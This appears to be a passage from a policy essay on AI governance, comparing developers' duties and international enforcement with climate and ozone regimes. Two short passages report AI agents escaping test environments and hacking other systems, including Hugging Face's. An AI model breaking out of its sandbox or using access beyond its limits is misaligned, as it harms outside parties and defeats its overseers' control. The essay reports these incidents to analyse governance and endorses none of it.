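Developers that influence the law owe more than compliance, because obeying a rule is poor evidence of good conduct if the company helped weaken it. A developer should at least publish the bills it proposes and support rules as strict as its own warnings imply. If the resulting law is less strict than that, the developer should take the missing precautions anyway.

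AI developers that say they cannot slow down without their rivals could also have a duty to develop ways of verifying a joint slowdown, even before any government asks them to. Barry and Macdonald's account of sweatshops suggests this duty by analogy. Clothing companies used to say that they could not control distant subcontractors, and campaigners replied that the companies should build systems to monitor them. Barry and Macdonald also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner to hold companies liable for harm caused by their failure to coordinate.

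### What international bodies can enforce

At the end of 2026, no international body can stop a developer anywhere in the world from training or releasing a dangerous model. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts assesses evidence about AI, and governments discuss AI at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can issue binding rules. Several countries have public institutes that test models and compare testing methods through an international network, but the network cannot block a release. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It relies on meetings of its members for oversight, not on a court or fines.

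Rules for military AI are no further along. In November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The European Union has the strongest powers of any body above the level of a single state. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For OpenAI, 3% of annualised revenue would be about $1.5 billion, or roughly 12 days of its expected cash burn this year. Losing access to the European market would hurt it much more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported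 in December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, it does not cover some of the most dangerous work.

The climate regime is more developed than AI governance but not much stronger. Nearly every country belongs to it, and its members share a temperature goal, report their emissions in a common unit and meet every year. AI governance has no equivalent goal or unit. But Jamieson points out that the UN climate convention cannot bind or sanction countries that do not agree to it. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

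### Is climate governance too slow to be a model?

Governments took 23 years to get from the climate convention to the Paris Agreement, and 2024 was the first full year more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. AI may allow far less time. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between one annual climate summit and the next. Reviewing progress every five years, as the Paris Agreement does, would be too slow at that rate.

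This is a strong objection to copying the institutions but a much weaker one to the ethics, because governments can ignore duties they really have. The causes of the slowness also apply only partly to AI, since far fewer companies and states would have to agree. But *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so the case for restraint is harder to make for AI.

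Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 produced no change on the scale of the climate problem, although many campaigners had expected that a big enough disaster would force governments to act. The essay borrows an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to replace the old system. According to the essay, the same pattern followed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, as shock gave way to the reply that the company had switched the safeguards off for a test. AI governance has plenty of proposals but no broad movement behind them, so a warning shot may change very little.

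Environmental law can work faster when there are few producers. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases responsible and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. A few chemical companies made most of those gases, much as a few companies develop frontier AI, whereas carbon dioxide has many sources. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers, while AI developers have no comparably safe product that can do everything their most capable models can.
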